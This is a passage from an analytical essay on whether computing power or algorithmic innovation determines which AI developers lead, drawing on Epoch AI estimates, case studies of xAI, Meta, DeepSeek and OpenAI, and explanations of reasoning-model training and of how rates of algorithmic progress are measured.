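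It is also hard to tell how far computing power causes a lead and how far it results from one. Anthropic spent little in 2023 by today's standards. It then made models that people wanted to pay for, and it buys much of its compute to run those models for customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 also went to serving users. So part of the gap in compute results from being ahead. Defenders of the view can answer that the revenue pays for the next round of chips. That is true, but in that case something other than compute may have started the process.

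The companies with the most chips also pay researchers the most, so their lead might come from computing power or from talent. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers at MIT have used statistical analysis of many models to try to separate the effect of compute from developers' other advantages.

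Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It thinks greater efficiency, including what followers learn from the leaders, probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it doesn't rule this out and describes its evidence as limited. Part of that evidence is that the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly steady. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this is because the compute gap has stayed steady too, but it has good data only on the compute for individual training runs, where the gap has grown somewhat. Even if both gaps have been steady, that is weak evidence that one drives the other, because neither has changed enough to show whether the other changes with it.

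### Open models and the owners of the infrastructure

Some critics of the industry cite the importance of compute to dispute the idea that open AI spreads power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in their 2024 Nature paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They grant that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a model. But they deny that this by itself does much to loosen a few large companies' hold on the industry, because building a large model and running it for many users still takes computing power that those companies own.

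Widder and colleagues extend the argument to free software. Meta created PyTorch, and Google created TensorFlow. When outsiders learn and improve these tools, their work fits easily into the systems of the company that made the tools, and that company gets some of the benefit without paying. They also object that companies call models open when they have released only the weights, and then use the good name of open source to lobby for lighter regulation.

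Their claim is about power and doesn't depend on who has the most capable model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Hindustan Times lists commitments by Anthropic of about $161 billion linked to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Google and SpaceX sell capacity to Anthropic and also build competing models.

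Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. It also quotes Brett Winton of ARK Investment Management, a fund that holds shares in both companies, who thinks SpaceX can charge very high prices because it could use the chips for its own models instead. This is close to what Widder and colleagues describe, except that the company renting the chips is one of the richest AI developers in the world.

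Owning data centers hasn't put SpaceX's own models in the lead, though. The company has leased all of its first Colossus data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to a developer of competing models. Infrastructure owners can collect a large share of the money while other companies lead in capability. The argument in Nature is therefore stronger on profits and bargaining power than on who builds the best model.

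### xAI, a newcomer with a very large cluster

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. By November xAI had its first model, Grok-1, which it compared with GPT-3.5. In 2024 it built the first Colossus computing cluster in Memphis, and by its own account had 100,000 H100s running there after 122 days. It then doubled that number.

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and an early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Grok 4 followed in July and scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. That was nearly double the best earlier score from a commercial model.

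xAI went from nothing to roughly the frontier in about two years, which fits this view well. It also fits the openness view, because xAI could hardly have moved so fast if OpenAI and Google had kept the necessary methods secret. The case suggests that money and published knowledge are enough to catch up, at least for a skilled team.

That condition matters because Musk's co-founders came from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and one of them, Jimmy Ba, co-invented Adam, for years the most widely used optimizer in deep learning. Nobody tested the same team on a tenth of the hardware, which would have separated the effect of the people from that of the chips.

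xAI didn't pull ahead either. Epoch AI explains that the best models aren't always those with the most training compute, and gives Grok 3 and Grok 4 as examples of models that were probably inefficient for their size. A huge cluster got xAI close to the leaders, but something other than computing power kept it behind them.

### Meta, which had the chips and stumbled

If compute were enough to lead, Meta should have been at or near the front in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg had said the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, several times what xAI had at the time, and Llama 3 405B had come close to the best closed models in performance.

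Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It announced that Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but it had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked about thirty places lower when the site tested it. Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but held it back. Its leaders reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. That summer, Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work and spent heavily on hiring.

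This looks like a clear counterexample, but the size of the training runs complicates it. Llama 4 uses mixture of experts, so the N in the 6ND rule should count only the parameters that take part in processing each token, which is 17 billion for both models. Meta gave the training data as about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. That works out at

$$6 \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \times (40 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{24}$$

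FLOP for Scout and about 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Llama 3 405B had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵, or roughly 9 and 17 times as much. So the models that disappointed people in April 2025 were fairly small runs by Meta's own standards. (The estimate is a little unfair to them, since Meta trained some of the Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one and had them learn from its outputs, so they also drew on compute that 6ND leaves out.)

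Meta did use a lot of computing power on Behemoth. With 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, the model would have needed around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama 3 405B. Meta's decision not to release it is better evidence against the view than anything about Scout and Maverick. But outsiders could not test Behemoth, and Meta changed the architecture, the data and much of the training procedure between Llama 3 and Llama 4, so they cannot tell which of these went wrong.

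Owning many chips didn't guarantee a good model. People who hold the compute view can accept this, since few people claim that hardware alone is sufficient. But they have to give up the idea that chip counts predict how developers rank.

### What researchers say holds them back

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers about what went into their projects, how the projects turned out and what had made them difficult. The respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, although many people assume that universities suffer most from a lack of chips. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and said they needed more.

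Researchers probably choose projects that fit the computing power they have, which limits what the survey can show. A doctoral student with one graphics card will pick a question they can study with it, then truthfully report that compute wasn't the problem. Somebody whose idea needed ten thousand chips probably never started, so they have no project to report.

The heavy users of compute do the work that most resembles frontier development, and their answers are consistent with the view that compute decides who leads. The other respondents' answers suggest that much useful AI research doesn't need frontier-level hardware, which can be true even if compute decides who leads. The survey also predates most of the recent growth in spending, and the balance may have shifted since.

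Gelles and colleagues warn that if governments subsidize researchers' compute but do nothing about talent and data, the subsidies could cause or worsen the inequalities they were meant to reduce.

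## The view that new methods still decide

The compute view holds only while the leader and its rivals have about equally good methods. People who take the third view think this is true for a few years at a time, until somebody finds a better way to train models. They accept that large training runs help, but argue that adding compute to an old method eventually helps less than a new method would.

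### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that modern AI has been through two periods and is entering a third. In the first, from about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. In the second, from about 2020 to 2025, after GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, they mostly scaled up one method, pretraining. He expects the third to be another age of research, this time with big computers.

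Scaling suited companies, he said, because it carried little risk. A company knows it will get something from a larger pretraining run but may get nothing from paying researchers to think. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a run 100 times larger would transform what models can do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep improving models but "something important" will still be missing.

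Sutskever thinks the missing part is a better way of learning. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that a model is trained on, and they make fewer strange mistakes with what they know. Evolution might explain this for sight or movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but it can hardly explain it for mathematics or programming. He infers that people have a better general learning method, which a machine could perhaps share. He admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the problem harder. Even if he is right, his argument only suggests that a better method exists, and we can't infer from it who will find that method.

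Sutskever thinks a newcomer could find a new method, because past discoveries took little hardware. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips (GPUs). The experiments in the Transformer paper used at most 64 each. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would recognise the next one. OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that his rivals divide their research compute among many products and projects, and that his company has enough to show whether its ideas work.

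Sutskever has an obvious interest in this being true. But he concedes that much more compute helps to build the very best system, and that it becomes one of the big differences between developers when everyone works within the same paradigm. So his disagreement with the compute view is largely about how long the current paradigm will last.

### What Aschenbrenner thought secrets were worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, put a number on new methods in *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the American government to help AI companies protect their secrets from China. His starting point was that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. A developer whose methods are t years ahead of a rival's then has an advantage of

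$$\frac{g_{\text{leader}}}{g_{\text{follower}}} = 10^{0.5t}$$

A two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having 10 times the rival's compute, and a four-year lead to having 100 times. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he estimated that those secrets were worth 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold.

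He knew that the record up to then did not seem to fit this view. Several companies had good models, and their quality depended mostly on how much money they had raised. He thought this was because, until a couple of years earlier, researchers had published nearly everything, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla results. The leading companies had since stopped doing so, and he therefore expected them to move far ahead of open models within the next couple of years.

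That hasn't happened so far. Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind, and at Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a four-month lead in methods is worth a factor of about 1.5. The comparison is rough, since a lag in capabilities needn't equal a lag in methods. Aschenbrenner's forecast is also hard to test, because he made an exception for secrets that leak at once and thought the companies' security was terrible. But if new methods do leak within months, they can help the field a great deal and still give their inventor only a short lead.

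### How a model learns to reason

The best recent example supporting this view is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Training starts from an ordinary pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a computer can check. One such problem is "What is the sum of the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100?" The model writes out its working and then its answer, one token at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so four attempts at the problem produce four different solutions. One might list all fourteen multiples and reach 735, while another leaves out 98 and reaches 637.

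A program then compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0. Nobody grades the working. In the simplest version, which follows the policy-gradient method Williams described in 1992, the weights θ change after each attempt in proportion to

$$(r - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here r is the score, b is a baseline (roughly the expected score on this problem), x is the problem, and π is the probability the model gave to the token y that it wrote at step t. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if the attempt beat the baseline, and less likely if it fell short.

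Training then repeats this over many problems. A solution in which the model checks its list and notices the missing 98 is more likely to end at 735, so checking becomes more common. So do other useful habits, such as abandoning an approach that isn't working. Many of these habits take extra tokens, so solutions tend to get longer. Developers often show the model some worked examples first, but the later improvement comes from its own successes and failures.

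The signal is crude because, as Sutskever explained to Patel, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets any score, and that score then applies to every step, including bad steps in a solution that happened to come out right. These errors average out only over many attempts.

This also means the training takes a lot of compute. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one, so generating a 10,000-token solution takes as much compute as pretraining on about 3,300 tokens of text. Pretraining would correct the model on each of those 3,300 tokens, while the solution provides only a single right-or-wrong signal, and updating the model on it takes additional compute.

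### A gain of about ten

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. They divided that amount by the compute used to train the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from, which gave the compute-equivalent gain.

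For o1, which they assumed was built on GPT-4o, the gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They also estimated gains on two mathematics tests and for two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

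Part of the gain, though, comes from using more computation each time someone runs the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, each a factor of a little over 3 in the tenfold total. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. An answer that once took 500 tokens could therefore take 10,000 to 30,000, and the operations needed to generate it grow at least in proportion.

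The estimate has other weaknesses. Outsiders don't know for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and only a few models had enough data for a curve. The method also doesn't account for other improvements in pretraining over the same period, which may have made the gain look smaller than it was. The tests favor tasks with checkable answers, where this kind of training works best. On about a tenth of the benchmarks examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They showed little progress at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph.

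Other measurements also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models, since o1-preview came out five months after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Progress didn't speed up on a fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

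Still, even a gain of 5 would be very large for one change in training. Getting the same improvement from pretraining alone would have taken years of spending on chips, and there may not be enough text in the world to match the biggest gains on the list that way.

### Two methods from DeepSeek

OpenAI already had plenty of compute when it built o1. For a newcomer, it matters more whether a poorer company can also invent something important. Supporters of this view often point to DeepSeek, which introduced two widely admired methods in 2024. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity might help, because a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, while a company with enormous ones has reason to stay with what it knows works.

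*Multi-head latent attention* saves memory while a model generates text. Attention works through many parallel units called heads. For each token it has read, each head stores a key, which it uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. The model keeps all of these so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Suppose a small model has 4 heads, and each key and each value consists of 8 numbers. Every layer then stores 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method instead compresses the token into one short list, say of 8 numbers, from which all the heads can recover their keys and values:

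$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

The vector h is the layer's full description of the token, and the model stores only c. Training adjusts the three matrices so that c keeps the information the heads use. The model can combine the matrix for the keys with a later step, so it never has to compute the full keys.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and a key or value has 128 numbers. It stores 512 compressed numbers per token and layer, plus 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, a solution of 10,000 tokens would take up this much memory:

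| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | 40 GB |
| Sharing keys and values among heads, as in Llama 3 405B | 2,048 | 2.5 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 0.7 GB |

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so with ordinary attention two such solutions would fill it. The method uses 57 times less memory than ordinary attention but only 3.6 times less than the sharing that Meta was already using, which is the fairer comparison. The method does little to reduce the operations in pretraining. It helps most when a developer serves many users or generates long solutions for reinforcement learning.

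*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, reduces the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs by changing where the baseline b comes from. The usual method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. This prediction, called a value function, can reveal a mistake before the attempt ends, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game is over. But the second network is often as large as the model itself. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter with a common way of storing weights, gradients and optimizer records, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB and a second network of the same size needs another 112 GB.

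GRPO does without the second network. The model attempts each problem several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one attempt out of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. These advantages replace r − b in the update. The developer saves the 112 GB and doesn't have to train the second network, but has to generate several attempts per problem. If all four attempts are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

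Researchers disagree about whether dropping the value function was a lasting improvement. Patel raised DeepSeek's argument that a long solution can take so many paths that it may be too hard to predict the outcome partway through. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He expects value functions to come back, because they would let a model learn from a bad turn long before it reaches an answer. He thinks they speed up reinforcement learning but don't make anything new possible.

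DeepSeek published both methods, so its richer competitors could use them too. The methods show that a company without a frontier-level budget can improve the standard recipe, but not that it can keep the benefit to itself.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's own models offer a more direct comparison between size and method. Each earlier generation of GPT took roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Yafah Edelman and colleagues concluded in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

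GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model without reasoning training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. For GPT-5, OpenAI took a smaller model and put the effort into post-training. Edelman and colleagues illustrate the saving with round figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could reach the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million. (They take the factor of ten from estimates like Ho and Berg's, so their example isn't independent evidence for it.)

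This comparison is stronger than most in the debate because the two models came from the same company within six months of each other, so differences in talent or access to chips can't explain much of the result.

GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. Epoch AI counted only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. OpenAI had to learn how to use the new techniques before it could save any compute with them.

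The saving was also likely to be temporary. Post-training had typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so a developer could multiply it several times without adding much to the total. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Edelman and colleagues thought OpenAI hadn't applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

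That prediction seems to have been right. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run when it launched in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it was the first run to use more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither man said how many operations the run took, which also depends on how long and how efficiently the chips ran. Clark added that, on the tests OpenAI follows during pretraining, Astra improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on its own predecessor.

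Less than a year after Sutskever said the age of scaling was over, his former company got a large improvement from its biggest training run yet. That counts against the strongest reading of his timetable. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, and the company hasn't published anything that would let outsiders separate their effects.

### Where the big inventions came from

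One can accept all of this evidence and still argue that new methods mostly strengthen developers who are already rich. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It argues that this is unsurprising because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can hire the best-paid researchers.

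Some ideas are hard even to recognise with little computing power. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grew with the size of the training run, so somebody who tested it only in small runs would have seen an improvement but underestimated its size. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a developer who can run only a few attempts at each hard problem may get no successful ones to reinforce.

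Sutskever's history of small experiments doesn't really resolve this. The Transformer's inventors used few chips by today's standards, but they worked at Google, and other companies then spent billions turning their design into chatbots. OpenAI had led the scaling of language models for years before it produced o1. Its wealth may have made the invention possible, or it may have just employed the right people, and there have been too few inventions of this size to tell which.

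The size of the gain also matters. Even a secret as valuable as reasoning training would only let a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute match the leader. OpenAI already had the compute when it found the method, so the gain extended its lead, but only for the months it took others to copy the method. DeepSeek's two inventions reduced the compute that every developer needs for long answers and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI stayed in front.

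## How fast methods have improved, and how that is measured

Aschenbrenner's estimate of what secrets are worth was based on compute efficiency improving 3.2-fold a year. Researchers have been trying to measure this rate since 2020. Their central estimates for language models run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and one critic has argued that the most cited figure could be many times too high. The rate determines how long a newcomer must wait before they can match an existing capability with the compute they have. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about two years at 3-fold a year, but less than seven months at 60-fold.

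### What compute leaves unexplained

Researchers have to infer how much methods have improved by comparing models from different years. They note how much compute each model took and how well it performs, then fit a curve that relates performance to compute and date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same compute, the researchers credit the difference to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as a residual, which is the growth in output that extra labor and machinery don't explain.

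In the simplest version, a model's capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

Here k is how much compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose a 2023 model used 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 1.60 on some scale, a 2024 model used 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 2.30, and k is 0.168. The tenfold increase in compute explains 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 of the 0.70-point improvement, and the other 0.31 is attributed to better methods. Gaining those 0.31 points from compute instead would have taken a further increase of e^(0.31/0.168), or roughly 6 times, so methods are estimated to have improved 6-fold over the year.

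b includes anything that improves the score without adding to C, such as better training text or a better learning rate for an unchanged architecture. It also includes errors in C, which outsiders have to estimate because developers rarely publish their training compute. If the 2024 model in the example actually took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated gain falls from roughly 6 to roughly 2. Training a model to do well on the particular tests in the scale raises b as well. "Algorithms" in these estimates therefore means everything except compute, and the estimates don't separate out how much of it is data.

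### From AlexNet to 2023

The earliest well-known estimate came from direct measurement, with little curve fitting. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 1.7-fold each year.

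Their compute figures are more reliable than most because they ran the training themselves. But the estimated pace of improvement can vary by a factor of about ten depending on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. If the target is hard, old methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so new methods seem to account for all the progress.

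In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found a faster rate, a halving every 9 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them, spanning eight orders of magnitude in compute. Their measure was how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate terms for model size N and training data D, and let both count for more as time passes:

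$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

In the formula, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. Under this formula, a billion-parameter model from 2022 behaves like a much bigger model from 2015. The researchers tried about 90 variants and picked one that did well at predicting the performance of models they had left out of the fit.

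"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain each year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Compounding the 2.7-fold gain over a little more than ten years gives the 22,000-fold improvement often quoted for 2012 to 2023. That total is very uncertain, since compounding the two ends of the interval over ten years gives about 340-fold and about 100 million-fold. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since recalculated the yearly interval with updated data as 1.5-fold to 64-fold, with the same central estimate.

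### Estimates from models since 2023

These older estimates cover only pretraining and are based on how well a model predicts text. For recent models, researchers would rather measure what the models can do, but a benchmark can't show further progress once the best models score nearly 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto one scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability S and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

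$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(S - D)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place an early model and a late one on the same scale even if they had no test in common.

To find k, the researchers used families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168, and b at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

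A small change in k makes a big difference, because k sits in the denominator of an exponent:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year, and it depends on twelve models from one company. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it.

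They also analysed the data in other ways. When they found k by drawing one line through all the models, the gain fell to 2.7-fold a year. That figure is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach counts some of the gain from methods as gain from compute. Fitting capability to compute and date together gave 20-fold. Looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

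*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses that last method. Aaron Scher did the analysis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. For each level of performance on the Artificial Analysis index, he tracked the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach it so far. The median decline across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average using his own subjective weights was about 60-fold per year.

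One level produced a rate of almost 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later, apparently with far less compute. The high rate reflects Grok 3's inefficiency, not a huge discovery made that week. When Scher excluded Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to check whether inefficient models were driving his results, the average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16.

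Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a roughly 40-fold improvement in training efficiency per year. It also writes much longer answers, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training. After weighing the other literature, his best guess for the coming year was a 20-fold improvement, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

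Estimates from 2026 haven't settled how fast methods are improving. Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and guessed that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure for the price of running open-weight models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given score on hard science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

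| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, models since 2023 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
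| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | none given |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training, and its data ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training gave about a 10-fold gain. If a one-off gain of that size were spread over two years, it would add a factor of 3.2 a year, raising a 3-fold annual rate to about 9.5-fold during that period. This is close to Ho's current guess, though part of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers rather than better training. The evidence is also weakest for post-training,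 because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has informally estimated a 3-fold gain a year from post-training, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

The estimate also depends on which models go into the fit. Ho and Denain got their 6-fold figure by following the most capable models at each date, which aren't always efficient. When they instead followed the models with the best methods for their compute, they got 9-fold.

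MIRI measured catch-up progress, which starts from a capability that some model already has. A follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the target is reachable, so catching up can be faster than moving the frontier with fixed compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing AI through limits on compute, gives estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The paper asks when dangerous models will become cheap to train, so the catch-up figures are the relevant ones for it. Using the 60-fold figure to predict how fast the leaders will improve would be a mistake.

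Catch-up estimates also tend to be too high when there is little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold monthly improvement over a year gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

Training models to do well on benchmarks could inflate all the recent figures. Ho and Denain compared benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't, and measured capability was only 0.12 points higher on the advertised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With k at 0.168, though, 0.12 points equals the gain from doubling compute.

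Comparing two models is a simpler check that doesn't need a big dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. According to Epoch AI, the difference implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Improvement of at least a few-fold a year therefore seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### Whitfill's objection

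The statistical estimates also have a problem that more data of the same kind won't fix. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula in Ho's 2024 study assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and the quality of a developer's methods partly determines how much compute and data it chooses to use.

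Suppose one company has excellent methods and can lead with a modest dataset, while its rival makes up for poor methods with ten times as much data. The two models perform about equally well. The regression sees that ten times the data bought nothing and concludes that data hardly matters. But then larger datasets can't explain much of the improvement over the years either, so the regression credits more of it to the passage of time, which stands for better methods. In Whitfill's simplified version, with data as the only input, the regression is

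$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0)$$

and the estimated rate of progress is β_year/β. The selection effect makes β too small and β_year too large, so it inflates the ratio twice over.

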